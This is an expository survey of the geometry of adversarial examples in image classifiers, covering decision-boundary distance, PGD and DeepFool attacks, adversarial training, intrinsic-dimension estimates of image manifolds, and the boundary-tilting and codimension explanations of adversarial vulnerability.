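# The geometry of adversarial examples: decision boundaries, data manifolds and off-manifold perturbations

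## Decision boundaries, data manifolds and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts people can hardly see. The network then classified every altered image in one of their figures as an ostrich. Biggio and colleagues independently reported the same weakness that year. Image classifiers have become much more accurate, but ordinary training still leaves them vulnerable to these changes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested one network that labels 94.78% of its test images correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker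 could alter each image slightly.

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, with one or more regions for each class. If a tiny change to an image changes its predicted class, the image must lie very close to a decision boundary, the border between regions of different classes. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about why these boundaries run so close to images.

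### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A photograph from the ImageNet dataset has 150,528 numbers at the usual resolution. If we treat an image's n numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in n-dimensional space, and n is called the ambient dimension.

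A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. With only two classes, A and B, a single function f(x), the score of A minus the score of B, is enough to describe the classifier. It predicts A where f is positive and B where f is negative, and the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

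Measuring how close an image is to the decision boundary requires a measure of the size of a change, and the literature mostly uses two. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the most common limit in CIFAR-10 experiments is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives an L2 norm of 1.74.

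An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The boundary distance of an input is the length, in a stated norm, of the shortest perturbation that moves it across the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance in the L2 norm.

### The distance to a flat boundary

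When the boundary is flat, there is an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Adding a perturbation r changes the value to f(x) + w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). Among all perturbations of a given length, the ones parallel to w change f the most, by ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore points along w (or directly against it), and

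boundary distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, with r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

The weights w are also the gradient of f, the list of rates at which f changes with each coordinate. So the distance equals |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, an expression that also makes sense for curved functions.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 equals 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 at the point (4, 2). Its gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so the point is 10/5 = 2 away from the decision boundary f = 0. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which lands on (2.8, 0.4), where f = 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0. Changing x₁ alone takes a step of about 3.33, and a step in the direction (4, −3) never reaches the boundary because it runs parallel to it.

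In the L-infinity norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the distance is 10/(3 + 4), or about 1.43. We reach the boundary by lowering both coordinates by that amount. With thousands of coordinates, the sum can be very large even if no single pixel has much effect.

A real network's f is not linear, so the formula gives only a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. With more than two classes, one applies it to each rival class, using the difference between that class's score and the winning score, and keeps the smallest result. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats this calculation. It estimates where the nearest boundary is, steps to that point, recomputes the gradients there, and continues until the label changes.

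### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

The standard attack today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. The attacker first fixes the set of allowed changes, say everything within 8/255 of the original image in the L-infinity norm, and starts from a random point inside it. The attacker then computes how the network's loss (a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability) would respond to each pixel, moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed set back to its edge. In symbols,

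xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) ),

where y is the correct label, α the step size and Π the pulling back. *Auto-ART* (2026), a toolkit for robustness testing, uses 100 such steps of 2/255 by default. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because a shorter perturbation may exist. The bound can be far above the true distance. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured average perturbations of 4.7% of the image's L2 norm with the fast gradient sign method and 0.19% with DeepFool. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the older method applied one strength to the whole dataset. DeepFool does not find the minimum either. The shortest L2 perturbation must meet a smooth boundary at a right angle, because otherwise one could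 move along the boundary to a nearer point. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports measurements showing that DeepFool's perturbations do not meet the boundary at a right angle.

For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as a two-level problem: find the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for each image, and choose the weights that minimise the average of these losses. Geometrically, the aim is to move the decision boundary out of a small box around every training image.

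The usual measure of how well this works is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, within a stated perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Ten models that *Auto-ART* takes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, range from 43.21% to 70.69% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Another selection, in *VanillaBench* (2026), ranges from 27% to 64%, and those models classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly.

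These scores are upper bounds as well, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a better attack could lower them. Some evidence suggests that better gradient-based attacks would lower them only modestly. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. However, a gradient-based search could still miss an isolated point with a much higher loss.

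### The data manifold

Setting every pixel at random essentially always produces noise. Natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and only a limited range of changes, such as a shift in the light or an animal turning its head, leads from one natural image to another. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural inputs lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, whose dimension k, called the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller than the input dimension n.

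At a point on the surface, directions along the surface are tangent, or on-manifold, and directions perpendicular to it are normal, or off-manifold. The number of independent normal directions, n − k, is the codimension.

In the example above, suppose that all natural data lie on the horizontal line x₂ = 2, so n = 2, k = 1 and the codimension is 1. The shortest perturbation, (−1.2, −1.6), has an on-manifold part of length 1.2 and an off-manifold part of length 1.6, so 64% of its squared length is off the manifold. An attacker who had to stay on the line would need a step of 3.33 instead of 2. The chance baseline is the average off-manifold share for a perturbation in a random direction, (n − k)/n, which is one half here. For CIFAR-10, taking k = 26, the baseline is 99.2%, so almost any perturbation points almost entirely off the manifold.

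The figure of 26 comes from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They measured the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius grows like the radius to the power k, so they could estimate k from the ratios between the distances to the first, second and later neighbours. To check the method, they generated dog pictures from a model with only ten free inputs, and the estimates were around ten.

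Later estimates tend to be higher. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, applied several neighbour-based estimators to single classes. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, instead used diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the direction in which such a model removes noise points straight back at the manifold, so it is normal to it. They collected many of these directions around one image, counted how many were independent, and subtracted that number from n.

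| Dataset | n | Pope and colleagues, whole dataset | Huang and colleagues, two classes each | Stanczuk and colleagues, per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 12–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | not measured |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | not measured |

Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension differ by a factor of about ten. On synthetic images whose dimension Stanczuk and colleagues had set to 100, their diffusion method was more accurate, giving 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbour method gave between 34 and 40. Neighbour methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k, so the figures of Pope and colleagues seem closer to lower bounds than to central estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives 66 to 120 for the MNIST digits, but this is a weak check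 on the diffusion estimates because it closely follows the same method.

Diffusion-based estimates of intrinsic dimension also have problems. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that theirs changed with the network's architecture. Estimates also depend on how the data is prepared. One rose from 24.9 to 72.2 when Huang and colleagues evened out the contrast of ImageNet's koala pictures. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that eight estimators produced values from about 8 to 85 for the same images of the digit 1.

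The dispute changes little for photographs, since every figure in the table leaves about 99% or more of the directions off the manifold. It does matter for MNIST, where the chance baseline is 99% if k is 7 and 81% if k is 152.

"Manifold" is also probably not quite the right word, although there is good evidence that the data are low-dimensional. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes that real images concentrate near such a surface rather than exactly on it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that different classes sit on separate surfaces with different dimensions. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) objects to the name itself, since three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. The point where they meet does not look like a piece of a line.

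Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so every experiment that classifies perturbations as on-manifold or off-manifold uses an approximation, such as a generative model's output, a flat patch fitted through neighbouring images, or an artificial dataset with a known shape. The results are limited by how closely this approximation matches the true manifold.

### The first guess: rare pockets

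When Szegedy and colleagues reported their discovery of adversarial examples, they guessed that these were low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. Their MNIST results fit the claim about random sampling. For one small network, perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. In their closing discussion, they described adversarial examples as too rare to appear in a test set but, like the rational numbers, so densely spread that there is one near virtually every test case.

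Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that the analogy is at least coherent, using a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, yet errors lie arbitrarily close to every input. They objected that nothing explains why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy's group had suggested the high nonlinearity of deep networks as the cause, but their own results include a linear classifier, whose flat boundaries cannot form pockets, and it failed at nearly the same perturbation size (0.062). Later measurements of the space around images also count against isolated pockets.

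In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the opposite of the earlier explanation. They argued that networks are too linear, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. Tanay and Griffin argued that the boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the codimension of the data manifold, because training data cannot determine where the boundary goes in so many off-manifold directions. Others derive small perturbations from the ambient dimension together with the curvature of the boundary. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and colleagues (2021) proposed that the boundary stays close to the data manifold and bends around the training images in shallow dimples. Most recently, Salvatore and colleagues argued that the region a network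 confidently assigns to each class fills so much of input space that every image lies close to the region of every class.

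## The view that the boundary is tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed that a classifier's boundary can separate two classes of images perfectly and still lie close to them, if it tilts in directions in which the images hardly vary. This is possible because training and test images occupy only a thin part of input space, while the boundary runs through all of it. Test accuracy doesn't measure this tilt, because test images lie in the same thin part of the space as training images. The view also explains why random noise is harmless, since a random step in a high-dimensional space rarely points at the boundary.

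### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin wanted to replace Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that a linear classifier adds up tiny changes to many pixels. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε in the worst direction, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with n. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score also grows with n, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, once at 28 × 28 pixels and once with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Perturbations that fooled them on 99% of test images needed an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Enlarging an image this much multiplies its L2 norm by about seven, so the perturbations looked equally strong.

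This is a fairly gentle test of high dimension, because enlarged images mostly repeat neighbouring pixels. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran a similar test with a fixed L-infinity limit and images up to 112 pixels wide. Without regularization (a penalty on large weights), a linear classifier's loss under attack grew roughly in proportion to image width, much as the dimension argument predicts. With a suitably tuned penalty, accuracy under attack stayed at 96–100% of its value on the small images. So high dimension does seem to make a classifier more vulnerable, but only when its weights are not suitably penalized during training.

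Linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Pushing a black image towards the boundary turns its right half grey, and pushing further turns it white, so the attack produces a real member of the other class.

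They also doubted that the failures of linear classifiers on MNIST were the same phenomenon as those of deep networks. The perturbations that fooled the linear classifiers were plainly visible and looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like static.

### Adversarial strength and the deviation angle

Their baseline is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two means at the midpoint and at a right angle. For any other flat boundary, they reflect an image through it to get the mirror image, which is the nearest input the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. Under their strict definition, a boundary has no adversarial examples only if reflecting each class produces exactly the other class.

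Real classes almost never meet that condition, so they also define a graded measure. Let i and j be the class means and m(i) the mirror image of i. The adversarial strength is

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength is 0° when the mirror image of one mean coincides with the other mean, and it approaches 90° as the boundary gets closer to i. If the boundary passes midway between the means, the strength equals the deviation angle, which is the angle between the weight vectors of the classifier and the nearest centroid classifier.

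Two dimensions are enough to see this. Put one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so that x₁ is useful and nothing varies along x₂. Tilt the boundary by an angle θ:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ.

Every data point has x₂ = 0, so f has the same sign as x₁ at any tilt below 90°, and the classifier never makes a mistake. The weight vector has length 1, so each mean lies at distance |f| = cos θ from the boundary. This distance is 1 with no tilt, 0.5 at 60° and about 0.017 at 89°. At 89° the shortest perturbation points almost entirely along x₂, the direction in which the data do not vary.

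Now let x₂ vary a little, with the same normal distribution of standard deviation s in both classes. A point of the first class falls on the wrong side when x₂ < −1/tan θ, so the error rate is the probability that a normal variable lies more than 1/(s tan θ) standard deviations below its mean.

| Tilt | Boundary distance of the means | Error, s = 0 | Error, s = 0.01 | Error, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
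| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0 | below 0.001% | 3.9% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0 | 4.0% | 43% |

The error rate passes one in a thousand when tan θ is about 1/(3s), which puts the boundary roughly 3s from the means. High accuracy therefore only requires the boundary to be about three standard deviations from the means, measured along the direction of the tilt. If the data vary by a thousandth of a unit in some direction, the boundary can come within a few thousandths of a unit with almost no loss of accuracy.

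Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for a harder case, in which the data form a single normal cloud centred on the boundary, so that many points are near it from the start. With variances v along the tilt direction and V across it, tilting from angle a to angle b changes the label of a fraction

(1/π) [ arctan(√(v/V) tan b) − arctan(√(v/V) tan a) ]

of the data. For v/V = 10⁻⁶, going from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels.

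Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by whether the boundary is tilted and whether accuracy requires the tilt. Type 0 examples affect the nearest centroid classifier itself. Type 1 examples affect classifiers whose boundary deviates from that of the nearest centroid classifier only as far as it must to reach the lowest possible error rate. Type 2 examples appear when the boundary tilts further than that, so that a less tilted classifier would be less vulnerable and at least as accurate.

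### Why training tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute the unnecessary tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with noise and trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes. With regularization, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and deviated by about 3°. Without regularization, it deviated by 87°, which let it classify every training image correctly, including the noise. Although this second SVM was also linear, its adversarial perturbations were faint, high-frequency static like GoogLeNet's.

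On MNIST 3s and 7s, they trained SVMs at seven levels of regularization. The deviation angle was about 4° at the strongest level and 83° at the weakest. The average distance from the boundary to the two class means is half the distance between those means times the cosine of the angle, so it was about eight times smaller at the weakest level than at the strongest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights shifted towards low-variance directions. The weights never moved into directions with no variance, because a direction along which all images have the same value cannot help to separate them. Tanay shows the same dependence on regularization for 2s and 3s in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*.

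*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) explains why the penalty helps. A point's score is its distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. The SVM's loss for a point is zero once its score exceeds 1 on the correct side. If ‖w‖ is large, even a point very near the boundary reaches that score, so only misclassified points contribute much to the loss, and training tilts the boundary as far as needed to correct them. If ‖w‖ is small, no point reaches a score of 1, so every point contributes, and training lowers the total loss by increasing the average distance from the boundary. That average is largest when the boundary's deviation from the nearest centroid classifier is zero, so penalizing large weights pulls the boundary back towards that classifier.

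The penalty does this only when the classifier works on raw pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training so that each pixel had the same variance, a common practice, the SVM's deviation rose to about 86°. When they whitened the data, which gives every independent direction of variation the same variance, the deviation reached 90° and perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed the prediction. Rescaling magnifies directions in which the data barely vary, so a modest weight on the rescaled data corresponds to a very large weight on the original pixels.

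These two classifiers had test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than without rescaling. This counts against the overfitting explanation, because the extreme tilt came with better accuracy on new images. A less tilted classifier with the same accuracy may exist, but overfitting in the usual sense did not produce the tilt.

### When low-variance directions carry real information

In all these examples the low-variance direction is useless, and a good classifier would ignore it. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, consider a case where it is useful. They use the terms "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" loosely, to mean directions of high and low variance. Suppose that a classifier must separate birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having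 a beak varies little but separates all of them. A robust boundary would use the beak, but they argue that during training the classifier learns to use wing length quickly and the beak very slowly.

Gradient descent learns slowly along low-variance directions because it uses the same step size in every direction. The curvature of the loss along a direction grows with the variance of the data in that direction. The step size has to be small enough for the most sharply curved direction, or training becomes unstable, and steps that small make very slow progress along flat, low-variance directions. Optimization theorists call such a problem ill-conditioned. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed along the low-variance directions scales with the ratio of the variances. If wing length has 100 times the standard deviation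 of the beak feature, the beak feature takes about 10,000 times as long to learn.

The overlap between the classes also matters. If wing length alone separated them, training would quickly find a robust boundary. With a small overlap, the loss quickly falls to a low value achievable using wing length alone, then decreases so slowly that someone watching it would think training had finished.

Haldar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to too little learning along low-variance directions, while Tanay and Griffin attribute them to too much weight on those directions. The two accounts are compatible, because the effect of extra weight depends on the class means. It only brings the boundary closer to the data in a direction where the means coincide, but it can move the boundary away in a direction where they differ, as with the beak. Both accounts also explain why adversarial training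 works. Perturbing the training images spreads the data out in every direction, which speeds up learning along the low-variance directions and penalizes tilting, as the larger values of s do in the table above.

They disagree about what longer training should do. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks without adversarial examples for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under a PGD attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order optimizer, which takes larger steps in flat directions, and reached about 80% on MNIST for perturbations of L-infinity size 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had found 3.5% at that size for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with a standard optimizer gave about 60% accuracy under attack at size 8/255.

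The CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates the network's robustness. It would place an ordinarily trained network among the adversarially trained models on public leaderboards, and PGD was the only attack used. A network trained for thousands of epochs at near-zero loss can become so confident that the gradient of its loss nearly vanishes. PGD relies on that gradient, so it can then fail even when the boundary is close. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, rescaled their networks' scores before attacking them to avoid this problem. The journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), states the thesis more cautiously, saying that fragility "can arise" from poor convergence.

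Other evidence tends to support tilting. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared optimizers on seven datasets. Adam and RMSProp should partly relieve ill-conditioning because they enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients, but plain stochastic gradient descent gave the more robust network on all seven, at similar accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found faint frequencies in natural images that can be removed from the training data with almost no loss of accuracy. Nothing in training constrains how a network responds to those frequencies, and the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were sensitive to them. The comparison isn't decisive, because Adam adjusts its steps separately for each weight and can still be slow along a direction that combines many weights.

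If adversarial examples arise because the boundary is tilted towards the data, discarding low-variance directions should help defend against them. Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which this did not make networks robust. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites others in which attackers then needed considerably larger perturbations.

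### How far the account carries over to deep networks

A deep network's boundary is not flat, so it has no single tilt angle. Tanay says the simple picture does not apply to state-of-the-art networks. But a network that uses rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is exactly linear in a small region around each image, so one can still ask which way the nearest piece of boundary faces.

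Deep networks can have the weakness that Tanay and Griffin describe. Tanay and colleagues altered the first layer of a four-layer network that reads house numbers, making it respond strongly to low-variance directions. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median adversarial perturbation shrank from an L2 norm of 1.5 to 0.067. In a second experiment, a convolutional network learned to react to an imperceptible signal in low-variance directions even though only one training image in a thousand contained it. These results show that a network's boundary can be tilted without losing accuracy and that a network will learn faint signals if they predict the label, but they don't establish that ordinary training on ordinary images tilts the boundary.

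Regularization experiments come closer to ordinary training. Galloway and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST images enlarged to 84 × 84. A weight penalty raised accuracy under attack from 47.6% to 87.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. They also studied batch normalization, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network to equal variance, much like the rescaling that tilted the SVMs. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut accuracy under PGD from 27% to 10%. This fits the tilting account well, though Galloway and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of information about distances between inputs. The benefit of weight penalties decreases with depth. In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin found that a strong penalty made a small convolutional network more robust on MNIST and lowered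 its test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, but they conceded that penalties help less as models become more nonlinear.

Researchers have proposed competing explanations for the boundary's tilt. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes the boundary's orientation to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features overlap, so that changing one disturbs others. Shamir and colleagues claim that their dimpled manifold model includes tilting as a special case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

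Tanay and Griffin's boldest proposal was that deep networks suffer from type 2 adversarial examples, which come from tilt that does not improve accuracy and which better regularization could remove without reducing it. Results from a decade of robust training suggest that accuracy does fall. One group of robust CIFAR-10 models mentioned earlier classifies 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary network that Galloway and colleagues trained reached 95.9%. Some of that gap may come from too little data or imperfect training methods, but if the tilt did not help accuracy, removing it should not usually lower accuracy. Deep networks probably do have boundaries tilted along low-variance directions, and part of the tilt is useful because those directions help to classify ordinary images. If so, the linear account describes the local geometry fairly well, but overfitting is only part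 of the cause of the tilt.

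## The view that there are too many directions off the data manifold

The boundary can tilt towards the data if there is even one direction in which the data hardly vary. If the CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of 26, there are 3,046 directions off the data manifold at every point. No training image lies off the manifold, so a classifier can label every point on it correctly with a boundary almost anywhere around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, called this high codimension a key source of adversarial examples.

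### The tube around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat each class as a separate k-dimensional manifold. They draw a tube around the data that contains every point within a distance ε of a manifold. A classifier is robust to all perturbations of L2 size ε if it gives every point in the tube the label of the nearby class manifold. The tube has all n dimensions of the input space, while the manifolds have only k, so a robust classifier must label far more space correctly than one that only needs to be accurate on the manifolds.

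If the classes are far enough apart, some boundary classifies the whole tube correctly. The best such boundary is the set of points equally close to two classes, called the decision axis. It separates the tubes of different classes as long as ε is smaller than the distance from the data to the axis. The difficulty is learning such a boundary from a finite number of examples.

Adversarial training tries to make the network correct in a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a tube thin enough not to run into itself, N such balls fill at most a share

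N · (εᵏ / V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((n − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(n/2 + 1)

of it. Here V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They added up the volumes of the balls as if none overlapped. Then they divided by the volume of the tube, which is at least V times the volume of an (n − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε. With N and k fixed, the share shrinks towards zero like (2π/(n − k))^(k/2).

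Suppose the manifold is a flat 20 × 20 square with 225 training points in a regular grid, and ε = 1. The balls cover the whole square, but by the formula they fill at most 3.5/n of the tube, which is 35% in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.35% in 1,000.

The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface. With 100 normal directions, half of the tube's volume is more than 0.993ε away from the manifold. At that distance, a ball of radius ε around a training point reaches only about 0.12ε sideways, so it misses almost everything between the training points.

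This result depends heavily on the balls and the tube having the same radius. Suppose two parallel flat sheets are a distance of 2 apart, so that the decision axis is 1 away from each, and training makes the classifier correct within a ball of radius 1 around every training point. These balls cover a tube of radius 0.9 around the sheets if every point on a sheet is within √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 of a training point on that sheet. This requirement is the same for any codimension, so making the balls slightly wider than the tube removes the dependence on codimension but requires a denser training set.

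### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Moving the input straight off a flat sheet of training points adds the same amount to its squared distance from every point on the sheet, so the closest one stays the closest. The label changes only when the input gets closer to a point of the other class than to that one.

For the two sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that a nearest-neighbour classifier needs a training point within 2√(1 − ε) of every point, while adversarial training needs one within √(1 − ε²). The number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional sheet scales as the spacing to the power −k. Adversarial training therefore needs 2ᵏ/(1 + ε)^(k/2) times as many examples, which is at least 2^(k/2), or 8,192 when k = 26.

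The factor is enormous, but it depends on the intrinsic dimension k and not on n. It is also a worst case, because the proof places no constraint on the adversarially trained classifier outside its balls. Real networks extrapolate with some success, as their robustness to attacks on test images shows.

### Tests on circles, planes and digits

To vary only the codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces with more and more empty coordinates. They trained ordinary networks on 1,000 random points from each circle. Two gradient attacks succeeded more often as the codimension rose.

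They then ran adversarial training on two planes 2 units apart, using PGD with an L2 limit of 1. Perturbations smaller than 1 still fooled the trained networks, and the size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the networks more robust, but they remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

The nearest-neighbour results overstate the classifier's robustness, because the perturbations on both the circles and MNIST were computed against neural networks rather than against the classifier itself. At an L-infinity size of 0.5, it kept 78% accuracy on MNIST while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%. But a perturbation of that size can turn any image into the same uniform mid-grey, which a classifier can give only one label. No classifier could therefore keep more than about 11% accuracy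 against the strongest attack, the share of the most common digit. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, although the altered digits began to look like digits of the new class.

They also measured how closely the perturbations on the circles lined up with the normal directions. In codimensions 1, 10, 100 and 500, 88%, 97%, 96% and 93% of the perturbations were within 10° of the normal directions. For random directions, the shares would be about 11%, 41%, 92% and over 99.9%, so the alignment is striking only in low codimension. Even there, it does not show that the attacks were unnatural, because the shortest way from one circle to the other is also normal to the circle.

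### Weights that training never changes

The codimension argument explains why the data don't constrain the decision boundary off the manifold, but not why training should put the boundary close to the data. If a network ignored every off-manifold direction, perturbations along those directions could not change its output. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyzed a case in which networks do not ignore them.

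Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

that predicts one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. Suppose that all training inputs lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, and that training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ. For an input xⱼ with label yⱼ = ±1 and loss L(yⱼ f(xⱼ)), the gradient with respect to wᵢ is

yⱼ · L′(yⱼ f(xⱼ)) · uᵢ · xⱼ

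if wᵢ·xⱼ is positive, and zero otherwise. Everything in front of xⱼ is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the training input. Each training step therefore adds to wᵢ a combination of training inputs, and such a combination always lies in the subspace. The part of wᵢ normal to the subspace keeps its random initial value for as long as training lasts.

These frozen parts have no effect on the training data, since their product with any point in the subspace is zero. They do determine how the score changes when an attacker steps off it. At an input where a of the m units are active (have a positive input), the off-subspace gradient is the sum of uᵢ times the frozen part of wᵢ over those units. Standard initialization gives each weight in wᵢ a variance of 1/n, and Melamed and colleagues set each uᵢ to 1/√m or −1/√m. Each of the n − k normal coordinates of the sum then has variance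 a/(mn), so the gradient's length is about

√( (a/m) · (n − k)/n ).

This expression is about 0.7 when half the units are active and nearly all directions are normal, regardless of the number of training examples. Under the theorem, the length is at least 1/√2 times this expression with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16).

The distance to the boundary is then about |f(x)|/0.7, to first order. The logistic loss almost stops changing once every training point has a modest score on the correct side, so |f(x)| stays small for at least some of the data. The length of an image grows like √n if its pixel values stay in the same range, so the perturbation needed to reach the boundary is tiny relative to the image.

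A large gradient does not prove that a step along it crosses the boundary. In a second theorem, they construct a perturbation that does, with an L2 length of at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/a′) · √(n/(n − k)),

where a′ counts the active units that push the score the other way. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input. The theorem requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, with k = 26, only networks with eight hidden units or fewer satisfy this, though Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

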